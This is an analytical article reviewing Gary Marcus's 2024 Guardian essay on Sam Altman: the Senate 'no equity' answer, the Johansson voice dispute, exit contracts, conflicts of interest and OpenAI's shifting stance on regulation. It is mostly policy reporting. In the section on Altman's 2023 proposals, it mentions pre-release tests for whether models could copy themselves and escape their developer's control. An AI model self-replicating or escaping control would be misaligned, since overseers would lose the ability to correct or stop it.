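# Gary Marcus's 2024 Guardian essay on Sam Altman: its charges and how they have held up

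## What did the essay say, and what prompted it?

*OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people on Earth* is an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The Guardian published it online on 3 August 2024. Marcus accused Altman of misleading the US Senate about his finances, and of calling for regulation in public while OpenAI's lobbyists worked against it. He also sided with Helen Toner, a former director who said that Altman had lied to OpenAI's board. Throughout the essay, Marcus complains of a lack of candour, meaning a failure to tell people what they need to know, which can happen without saying anything false.

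Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought. His doctoral work was on how children learn the English past tense. He told Justin Hendrix in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024) that he has spent the thirty years since then studying when learning machines can handle cases unlike the ones they learned from. He thinks large language models, the text-predicting systems that run ChatGPT, handle such cases badly.

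Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he helped to found OpenAI as a charity. Four years later the charity set up a business to bring in money. The charity's board kept control of the business and could dismiss its chief executive. Altman often mentioned this power, according to Fortune (2023), and he told Bloomberg that "no one person should be trusted here". OpenAI therefore relied partly on its board to reassure people who wondered about its motives. The board can only provide that reassurance if it knows what the company is doing, so a charge of poor candour does more damage at OpenAI than it would at an ordinary company.

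### The hearing

On 16 May 2023, Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified under oath to a Senate judiciary subcommittee seeking ideas for AI law. The hearing made Marcus a prominent figure in the AI debate, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025).

Marcus was already critical of OpenAI when he testified. His opening statement, in the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), quotes OpenAI's founding promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and then describes the company as "largely beholden to Microsoft", its main investor. He told the senators that the big technology companies' plan came down to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should.

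Marcus was warmer about Altman himself. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had asked Altman for his "biggest nightmare", suggesting it might be job losses, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then said he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that the senators should find out what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Near the end of the questioning, Marcus told the senators that he was sitting closer to Altman than he ever had except once, and that "his sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically", for which Altman thanked him.

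Marcus vouched only for Altman's fears about AI, not for Altman's account of his finances or his company's conduct towards lawmakers. But the two men also agreed on a good deal of policy that morning, and Marcus understandably left thinking he had an ally. Both backed a new agency to license AI systems. Altman said he wanted to "echo support" for Marcus's call for international coordination. When a senator asked about the dangers of a new agency, Marcus agreed with everything Altman had listed and added regulatory capture, where big firms end up shaping the rules that bind them.

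In the Guardian essay, Marcus describes how his good impression of Altman wore off. Altman had "dazzled" in person, and Marcus had wondered whether his own earlier criticism was too harsh. Then someone sent him a tip about Altman's sworn statement that he had "no equity" in OpenAI. Marcus later learned that OpenAI had made a deal with a chip company in which Altman held a stake, and in June 2023 he learned that OpenAI had lobbied over the European Union's AI law. When the board fired Altman in November 2023 (he returned five days later), Marcus "wasn't all that surprised". He concluded that he, the Senate and the American people had "probably been played".

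Marcus hedges the charge with "probably". He infers Altman's insincerity from what came later and offers no evidence that Altman set out to deceive anyone at the hearing. Towards the end of the essay, he allows that Altman may have started with good intentions before, perhaps, "greed took over".

### The charges and the remedies

Marcus begins with OpenAI's publicity, which he had distrusted for years. He cites a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube that turned out to have sensors inside it. He says the "open" in the company's name had come to feel like a lie, and that its hints about imminent human-level AI were hype. He then makes his charges about Altman's finances and about regulation, recounts the firing, and quotes several people who had lost faith in him. They include Ellen Huet of Bloomberg, who had concluded that nobody can be sure Altman means what he says.

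The rest of Marcus's case against Altman comes mostly from the spring of 2024. He recounts Altman's quarrel with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a ChatGPT voice, and calls it typical of an industry that builds its products from other people's work and pays little or nothing for it. He lists safety researchers, including Jan Leike, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and complained of broken promises. He also describes exit contracts that kept former staff quiet. Finally, he quotes Toner, who said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases engaged in "outright lying".

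These items differ greatly as evidence. Of the events described here, Marcus saw only those of the hearing himself. Toner was a participant speaking in public, though not under oath. Huet and the other commentators were giving opinions, which mostly show that Altman's reputation had fallen, and Marcus introduces them that way.

Marcus also argues that Altman's judgement affects everybody, because Altman had a seat on a Department of Homeland Security advisory board and had sought investors for a $7 trillion building programme. He says other companies, including Anthropic, Perplexity and Microsoft, were on the same path of "hype and corner-cutting". He also faults the technology itself, because large language models are "black boxes" whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and he thinks they are unlikely ever to be safe. That last objection would apply even if Altman were perfectly honest.

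Marcus offers three remedies. He wants governments to oversee AI companies, and cites a June 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 80% of American voters preferred mandatory safety measures and government oversight to self-regulation. He also wants countries to jointly fund a research body like Cern, the European particle-physics laboratory, and citizens to "speak up".

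Marcus had been more specific under oath. When a senator at the hearing pressed him for details, he asked for a safety review like the US drug regulator's before any very large public release, an agency with power to recall products, and public money for research into trustworthy AI. The essay leaves out those details but expands his Cern proposal. In 2023 he described a neutral international body that would work on AI safety. When the Senate Judiciary Committee pressed him on how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly, he said this was "probably over my pay grade". In the essay, the body would also invent a new kind of AI that belonged to "humanity" instead of to a few companies. He does not explain who would pay for the body or run it.

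### Where it ran, and what it owed to the book

The essay appeared on the Guardian's website on Saturday 3 August 2024, but the page is tagged "The Observer" and credits its picture to "Observer Design". The Observer was then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. The likeliest explanation is that the Observer's editors commissioned the essay for the next day's issue and the website posted it first, although the tag and credit don't prove that it reached print.

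Six weeks later, on 17 September, MIT Press published Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*. The note at the foot of the essay mentions the forthcoming book but does not call the essay an extract. On publication day, Fortune ran a labelled extract, Marcus's *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024). It shares some material with the essay, including the Rubik's Cube and the "no equity" answer, though the two give different estimates of what Altman's interest was worth. But the essay relies heavily on events of May and June 2024, while the newest events in the extract date from the first months of that year. The essay looks like a new article that reuses a few of the book's examples.

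The extract also has a different target. In it, Marcus criticizes the whole industry's habits of persuasion, and he names Altman alongside Elon Musk, Meta's Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen. One of those habits, according to Marcus, is to "pretend" that AI is about to kill everyone, because this makes the product sound powerful and draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation. This is in tension with his 2023 testimony, in which he told senators that Altman's fears were visibly sincere. In the essay he still quotes those fears as a reason to worry, adding that errant AI could do far more harm than social media has. Altman could hold the fears sincerely and also profit from voicing them, but Marcus never quite says whether he thinks so.

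### The Johansson voice

In the Guardian essay, Marcus writes that Johansson "explicitly asked" Altman not to make a chatbot with her voice, and that Altman "proceeded to use a different voice actor" who sounded obviously similar to her. He adds that this was when some people lost trust in Altman.

The dates do not fit that account. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), its casting agency issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023, and the five selected actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July. One of them became the voice of Sky. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September 2023, about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later through her agent. OpenAI released Sky and the other four voices on 25 September. On 10 May 2024, three days before OpenAI unveiled a new model with more natural speech, Altman asked her team whether she would reconsider.

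That chronology is OpenAI's own, and the company added Altman's approaches to Johansson only in an update, after she had gone public. Reporting by the Washington Post supports it, drawing on documents, recordings and interviews with people involved in the casting. The Post's report, reprinted in the Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, found that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. The actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in her first voice test. Her agent told the Post that OpenAI had never mentioned to the actress either Johansson or *Her*, the 2013 film in which Johansson plays a virtual assistant. Joanne Jang, an OpenAI manager, said Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting and was not closely involved.

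So Altman did not go looking for a soundalike after Johansson turned him down. The essay also overstates what she asked of him. In her statement to NPR, which Quartz reprinted, she said Altman had offered to hire her to voice the system and she had declined, which is different from forbidding an imitation.

The remaining evidence is still awkward for Altman. He greeted the May 2024 demonstration with a one-word post, "her". According to Fortune (2024), Johansson said that OpenAI took Sky down only "reluctantly", after her lawyers wrote to ask how it had made the voice. Altman replied that the company had never meant Sky to resemble her, and apologised for not communicating better. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual-property lawyer, told the Post that the tweet and the late approach "would have to be explained" to a jury. Mitch Glazier, head of the American record industry's trade body, thought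 Johansson might have a strong case. He cited the singer Bette Midler, who won against Ford in the 1980s after the carmaker hired an impersonator for its advertisements. Ford, however, hired its impersonator after Midler had refused.

### The exit contracts

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned. For many staff, those shares were most of what they owned.

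Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any of its documents, and that he had not known about it but should have. On 22 May Piper published a second report, which included company papers from April 2023 that Altman had signed and that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. Chief executives sign many things they have not read closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew, but it makes his denial harder to believe. At best, he signed papers granting powers that he later called embarrassing.

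Marcus writes that former employees then signed a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and that "as a result" OpenAI backed down, but OpenAI had backed down before the letter came out. On 23 May, it wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and was releasing them from the promise, unless the promise was mutual. The letter was published on 4 June. Its thirteen signatories, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked more broadly for protection for employees who warn the public about the risks of AI. If outside pressure caused OpenAI's reversal in May, it came from Piper's reporting and the anger that followed.

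The charge still holds after this correction, because Altman admitted that the clause existed. The accusation about Johansson is much weaker once corrected, because the mistaken order of events was a large part of it.

### Reception

Business Insider covered the essay within two days in Lloyd Lee's *Sam Altman and generative AI can't be trusted, says leading expert* (2024), which summarised Marcus's claims that Altman had repeatedly misled the public about his financial stake and that his calls for regulation might not be genuine. Neither Altman nor OpenAI seems to have responded to the essay publicly. Altman has criticised an unnamed "mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings* links that remark to Marcus, but it does not address anything in the essay.

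The book drew more debate. Publishers Weekly's review, *Taming Silicon Valley*, called it "shrewd and levelheaded" and found its more ambitious proposals persuasive, including that the US government consider a universal basic income for people whose jobs AI replaces. Michael Rosen, a lawyer and a fellow of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, was much less impressed. In the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, he argued that Marcus blames software for human mistakes. Marcus took the black American founding fathers drawn by Google's Gemini as proof that nobody knows how to build reliable guardrails, but Rosen replied that Google had built the wrong guardrails and then fixed them.

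Rosen also rejects the book's main remedy, government regulation, because he thinks the largest companies want it to lock in their lead over smaller rivals. He would prefer guidelines that AI companies of many sizes draw up together through industry associations. Marcus had already argued in the book that voluntary standards fail because "the fox can't guard the henhouse". But he shares some of Rosen's concern about regulation, and warned the senators in 2023 about rules so heavy that "only the big players" could comply. Rosen's alternative has the same weakness, because big companies can dominate a trade association at least as easily as they can a government agency. He asserts that such associations can write independent and enforceable rules, but leaves the proof for his own forthcoming book.

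Rosen says almost nothing about Altman's honesty. He takes only one point on the subject from Marcus, the concession that Altman does appear to want his company to be regulated. In the essay, Marcus had limited this to "maybe a tiny part of Altman".

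## Did Altman mislead the Senate about his financial interest in OpenAI?

Altman's answer to the Senate was misleading, although nobody has shown that it was false. He said he had no equity in OpenAI, and there is no evidence that he held shares in his own name. But he did not mention his indirect stake, through a Y Combinator fund that had invested in OpenAI. Marcus was right about that stake, though he probably overestimated its value. Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI have turned out to be bigger conflicts of interest.

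### The "no equity" answer

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write for AI. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules, and Altman said he loved his current job.

The U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, contains the rest of the exchange. "You make a lot of money, do you?" Kennedy asked. Altman replied, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy said "Really?" and Altman said yes. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it."

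The charge that Altman gave a false answer fails on the known facts, but a true answer can still mislead. Equity in a company normally means its shares, and a person who owns part of a fund doesn't own the shares the fund holds. Few people with a pension in an index fund would say they have equity in Apple. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means it to mislead, because the questioner can ask a follow-up.

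Marcus makes the second accusation, which is much stronger. Kennedy had asked about income, and Altman brought up equity himself. When Kennedy asked "Really?", Altman had a chance to qualify his answer and didn't. Kennedy's joke about needing a lawyer only makes sense if he thought Altman had failed to get himself a share of OpenAI's success. Altman could have corrected that impression with one sentence about the fund, but he let it stand and added that he did the job because he loved it.

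In Altman's defence, the exchange was banter at the end of a senator's allotted time, and Kennedy had not asked him to list his investments. But Altman was under oath, advising Congress on how to regulate his own company. Whether he stood to gain from its growth was relevant to how far senators should trust that advice.

### From Marcus's newsletter to the witness stand

Marcus took the title of his December 2023 newsletter post, *not consistently candid*, from the board's explanation for firing Altman the month before. He wrote that "I have no equity in OpenAI" was "only half the truth", because Altman had a stake in Y Combinator, which had a stake in OpenAI. Marcus thought Altman must have known this because he had run both organisations. In a footnote, Marcus said OpenAI described the indirect stake as a "small investment", and he called on Altman and the company to disclose its value.

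Marcus repeated the charge in the Guardian essay eight months later and pointed out that OpenAI's own website acknowledged the indirect stake. This acknowledgment gives both sides a little support, since OpenAI was not keeping the stake secret by then but did think it worth mentioning when it explained Altman's position to the public.

Altman faced questions about it under oath on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing him and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. He confirmed that he held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). That stake had been public for more than two years, although Creative Collaboration's *Sam Altman’s testimony at Elon Musk’s OpenAI trial takes odd turn* (2026), a repost of a Mashable report, said Altman had admitted it "for the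 first time ever". His explanation for leaving the stake out of his Senate testimony was new.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman for not telling the Senate about his interest. According to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a reworded TechCrunch report, Altman agreed that he "didn't mention it in that testimony", but said he thought it was "well understood" what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor".

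Molo's retort was fair. Altman was talking to a senator who had just asked for plain English, not to venture capitalists, who might well understand "no equity" to allow for an interest held through a fund. "Passive" is also a slightly odd word for this holding. Altman was describing his role as a limited partner, who puts money into a fund and leaves the decisions to others. But he used to run the firm behind the fund, so he was unlikely to have missed its investment in OpenAI.

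Altman's lawyers objected to the whole cross-examination in a brief that accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. The Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence" after Molo named several people and government bodies that he believed Altman had lied to. Molo's job was to make Altman look dishonest, and his accusations alone prove nothing, but Altman himself confirmed both the Y Combinator stake and the omission.

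### What was the stake worth?

In his 2023 post, Marcus guessed that the indirect stake was worth at least "many tens of millions" of dollars. In the essay he supposed that it might amount to 0.1% of OpenAI, which would have been worth $86m at the company's $86bn valuation at the time.

In May 2026, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, reported that Y Combinator owned about 0.6% of OpenAI. He had heard this from one unnamed source who knows several OpenAI investors. At OpenAI's valuation of $852bn, that stake would be worth about $5.1bn. If the source was right, Marcus's 0.1% would be a sixth of Y Combinator's stake.

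That comparison is a little unfair to Marcus, because Y Combinator probably owned a larger percentage when he wrote. OpenAI raised enormous sums between his essay and Gruber's post, and issuing new shares makes each existing share a smaller part of the company. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page and so a weak source, lists SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia as owning about 21% between them, from investments made since October 2024. If all of that money bought new shares, a 0.6% holding in 2026 would have been about 0.76% at the time of the essay, and Marcus's 0.1% would have been about an eighth of Y Combinator's holding.

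An eighth is still a lot for one investor in a fund. A 1% share of the holding would have been worth about $6.5m when Marcus wrote and about $51m by May 2026. Altman's share could be much bigger, since people who run investment firms often receive part of the profits on top of the return on their own money. His share is not public, unless a court exhibit or filing gives it. Marcus's guess looks high, since it would be right only if Altman had a surprisingly large share of the fund.

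The stake may therefore have been a small sum to Altman, who was already a billionaire from other investments, so this particular interest probably didn't drive his decisions at OpenAI. That doesn't excuse the omission, because the senators couldn't weigh an interest they didn't know about.

### Has he received shares since?

Altman seems to have had no direct stake as late as the trial, although he came close to getting one. In September 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman* described a plan to restructure OpenAI's business and give him shares for the first time. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had discussed giving him equity but had not made a decision or talked about specific figures. Fortune (2024) called the week's reports of a large stake, and the denial that followed, a "major drama" over something routine at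 other companies.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. In February 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) still listed Altman's equity as zero and his salary as $76,000. The anonymous shareholder list from April also shows his stake as 0%.

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential preliminary papers for a stock-market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). This should eventually settle the matter, because a company has to publish its prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and the prospectus has to list its executives' shareholdings. Altman's Y Combinator interest might still not appear there, because the list covers shares a person can vote or sell, and a passive investor in a fund usually can do neither.

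### Rain and the Startup Fund

Altman can also profit from OpenAI without owning any of it, if OpenAI does business with companies he has invested in. Marcus raised this in 2023, just after Wired reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51m of chips from Rain, an AI chip start-up in which Altman had invested. Marcus wrote that if Altman was already working on the deal when he testified, he should have disclosed that as well.

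OpenAI had signed the agreement in 2019, four years before the hearing. It was a non-binding letter of intent to buy chips that Rain had not yet brought to market. This was a real conflict of interest, since even a non-binding order from OpenAI could help a young chip company attract investors. But it is a weak example of Altman enriching himself, and it had little to do with what Kennedy asked him.

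The OpenAI Startup Fund invests money from Microsoft and other backers in young AI companies. Despite its name, Altman legally owned it until March 2024, when OpenAI handed control to Ian Hathaway, one of the fund's partners. OpenAI said that the arrangement had been temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. If so, the remaining complaint is about candour, because Toner says he never told the board that he owned it.

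### Helion, Reddit and the meaning of recusal

Financial disclosures in the Musk trial revealed much larger interests. Altman had more than $2bn in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to GeekWire. He confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and that stake was worth about $1.65bn in late 2025. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that he also testified to a $600m stake in the payments company Stripe and to investments in Reddit and the chipmaker Cerebras.

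Helion and Stripe alone add up to $2.25bn, so Helion must account for most of the total. This makes the total less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI has never bought power from Helion. Altman said a 2024 agreement gave OpenAI "the opportunity to do that in the future". He also knew of a March 2026 agreement but said he wasn't familiar with the details.

But Altman could gain from Helion long before it delivered any electricity. An agreement with OpenAI makes a fusion company look like a better investment, and an investment from OpenAI could raise the value of everyone's shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500m in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35bn, more than six times its previous valuation. A sixfold rise would have increased his $1.65bn stake to about $10bn on paper.

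Altman's main reply is that he recuses himself from decisions in which he has a personal interest. He told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When Molo asked what his recusal covered in Helion's case, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI, and that he had left Helion's board in March 2026 so that the two companies could explore working together.

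Standing aside from the final decision is much better than voting on it, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. A chief executive can still suggest a deal and explain why the company needs it, and the people who vote will all know what the boss wants. If the Journal's account is right, Altman suggested a deal with Helion. He also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power, and until March he was doing that work while chairing the board of an energy company.

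Altman helped negotiate a $200m deal for OpenAI to use Reddit's data while holding a significant personal stake in Reddit. He said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. When OpenAI announced the partnership in May 2024, it disclosed that he was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. By OpenAI's account, other people made the final decision, but Altman had helped shape the deal. His explanation is reasonable if the directors limited what he could agree to, and it would be easier to accept if OpenAI published the terms on which he took part.

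Taylor said on the stand that Altman had been "forthright with me", according to AIChief. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Taylor also called Altman "transparent" and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions. As chair, Taylor is in a better position to know than any outside critic, and he was testifying in public. But his board is responsible for the arrangements, so he also has a reason to say they work.

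Outsiders have little to check Taylor's account against. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarised the Journal's report, says the board that took over after Altman's return tightened its conflict rules and set up an audit committee, but that OpenAI never published the details. The article also says Altman's portfolio includes hundreds of start-ups, so the rules may have to cover many deals.

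The evidence shows that Altman had large conflicts of interest, but not that he made money from them at OpenAI's expense. To prove that, someone would have to find a deal that OpenAI made on worse terms because of his stake.

### The House inquiry and the attorneys general

On 8 May 2026, four days before Altman testified, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to him about conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Comer said the committee was investigating whether executives use charitable money to inflate the value of companies they own. He cited the Journal's report on Helion and the news that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held stakes in two start-ups Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

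Comer wanted two things by 22 May: a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer or another officer who oversees the audit committee, and all of OpenAI's documents since 2015 on that committee and on its conflict-of-interest rules. He did not demand Altman's testimony, although The Decoder reported that he had. *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to Wieder's request for comment.

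A group of Republican state attorneys general wrote separately to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, asking it to examine the same issue before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The Decoder names six states, while Analytics Drift counts ten attorneys general. The attorneys general argued that index funds would have to buy OpenAI's shares soon after a listing, so state pension funds and ordinary savers would bear the losses if Altman's deals harmed the company. The worry is sensible for a company worth some $850bn, but it depends on Altman having engaged in the self-dealing that they wanted the SEC to look for.

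The SEC declined to comment, and it is unclear what either request has led to. SEC staff review a company's filings before it goes public, regardless of such requests. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the June filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in Altman's portfolio.

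## Was Altman's advice to governments sincere, and was it right?

OpenAI has opposed rules weaker than the ones Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, so Marcus's charge of inconsistency holds up well. But the lobbying Marcus had in mind when he wrote the essay is a poor example of it, and better examples came later. Marcus also argued that governments were relying on an oversold technology. He was wrong to think that progress might be running out, and partly right that the systems are unsafe.

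### What Altman proposed in 2023

Altman's plan at the 2023 hearing was strict. He told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that companies would behave better if the agency could put them out of business, and Altman agreed that it should have that power.

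Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He wanted it for when AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at many kinds of work. So he was not asking for a licence for GPT-4, the model OpenAI was selling at the time.

### The European Union's AI Act

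The lobbying that helped change Marcus's mind became public in June 2023, when Time obtained documents from the European Commission. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had tried to keep its products out of the draft law's "high risk" class, which carried strict requirements for transparency and human oversight.

In a seven-page paper in September 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high risk by default. It asked officials to drop an amendment covering AI that produces text or images people could mistake for human work, and said labelling would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, and permission to make safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

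OpenAI got much of this in the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That version left out the amendment, exempted systems that merely help people make decisions, and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's own influence is hard to judge. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at the request of EU policymakers and that it supported the law's goal.

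OpenAI sent its paper eight months before Altman testified, and the paper dealt with existing products, which he told Hirono he did not want to license. Both facts help his case. His behaviour after the hearing looks worse. Within ten days of asking the Senate for regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the new law. He soon withdrew the threat.

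Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, made a fairer complaint than Marcus. Leufer said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but rejected any proposal to make them the legal minimum.

### California's SB 1047

A much better example for Marcus came 18 days after his essay, on 21 August 2024, when OpenAI (2024) wrote to California State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans, test for catastrophic risks before release and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have protected whistleblowers. It was milder than Altman's own plan in one respect, because it did not require a licence.

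Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in the letter that federal agencies, which have the expertise, should handle threats such as biological and nuclear weapons. He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation and that companies might leave California. Some senior Democrats shared his doubts. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, had set out her concerns in a letter two weeks earlier (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

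Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He exaggerated slightly, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement powers to state officials. But Kwon didn't criticize the tests the bill required, which Wiener said OpenAI had already promised to carry out. Wiener also pointed out that a company couldn't escape the bill by leaving California, because it covered anyone doing business there.

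Kwon said OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, and he named three bills in Congress that it supported: one to give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one to give more researchers access to AI resources, and one to support AI education. None of them would have required OpenAI to get a licence, pass a test or accept an audit. Kwon didn't ask for what Altman had described to Kennedy, although this letter was an obvious place to do so if OpenAI still wanted it.

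Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two of the former employees Marcus had mentioned in his essay, drew the same conclusion. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They contrasted OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill and then judged it likely to do more good than harm. The two had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI, so they were not neutral, but Wiener also credited Anthropic with helping to improve the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the pair had mischaracterised the company's position, and pointed to Kwon's letter.

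In *Scoop*, a newsletter post he wrote after talking to Saunders, Marcus called the whistleblower protections one of the most important reasons to pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

### The 2025 reversal

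By 8 May 2025, Altman had publicly turned against prior approval. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman could still favour a gentler version. But his earlier proposal, an agency that licenses models and tests them before release, is a prior approval process, and he did not defend it.

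Altman was also less enthusiastic about federal AI standards than the other witnesses. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards for AI. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). The other three, including the president of Microsoft, said yes.

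Altman accepted some regulation. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and he told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. He said that different rules in every state would be "quite bad", and he wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

Altman's explanation for the change was thin. He told Schatz that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He also complained that Europeans get OpenAI's new products late because of the EU's approval process. The delay is a real drawback, but any licensing agency makes people wait, and he could have seen that in 2023. In his answer to Schatz, he had also compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust the plane without testing it. They trust it partly because regulators certify aircraft before they carry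 passengers, so the comparison supports his earlier position better than his new one.

Politics had also changed, as Donald Trump was back in the White House and removing AI rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Outsiders can't prove his motive, but the new position suited both his company and the party in power.

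### State laws and the 2026 proposals

OpenAI has preferred federal to state rules since at least the SB 1047 letter, although Kwon left some subjects to the states, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, from State Senator Steve Padilla's office, accuses the company of going further. OpenAI had announced a California ballot initiative on chatbots. Padilla said it would put the protections in his law, SB 243, into the state constitution, where legislators would find them very hard to strengthen. He was defending his own law, but if he was right about the effect, OpenAI was using one state measure to prevent others.

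In 2026 OpenAI and five other companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House accord of 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump. The agreement revives the outside audits in Altman's 2023 plan, but without an agency that can revoke a company's licence.

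Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. It would require approval before a company released an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither it nor the two other major proposals would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would therefore combine the approval process Altman wanted in 2023 with the patchwork of state laws he complained about in 2025. OpenAI's support or opposition will be better evidence of whether he meant his original advice than anything he said at the hearing.

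### How far the defence goes

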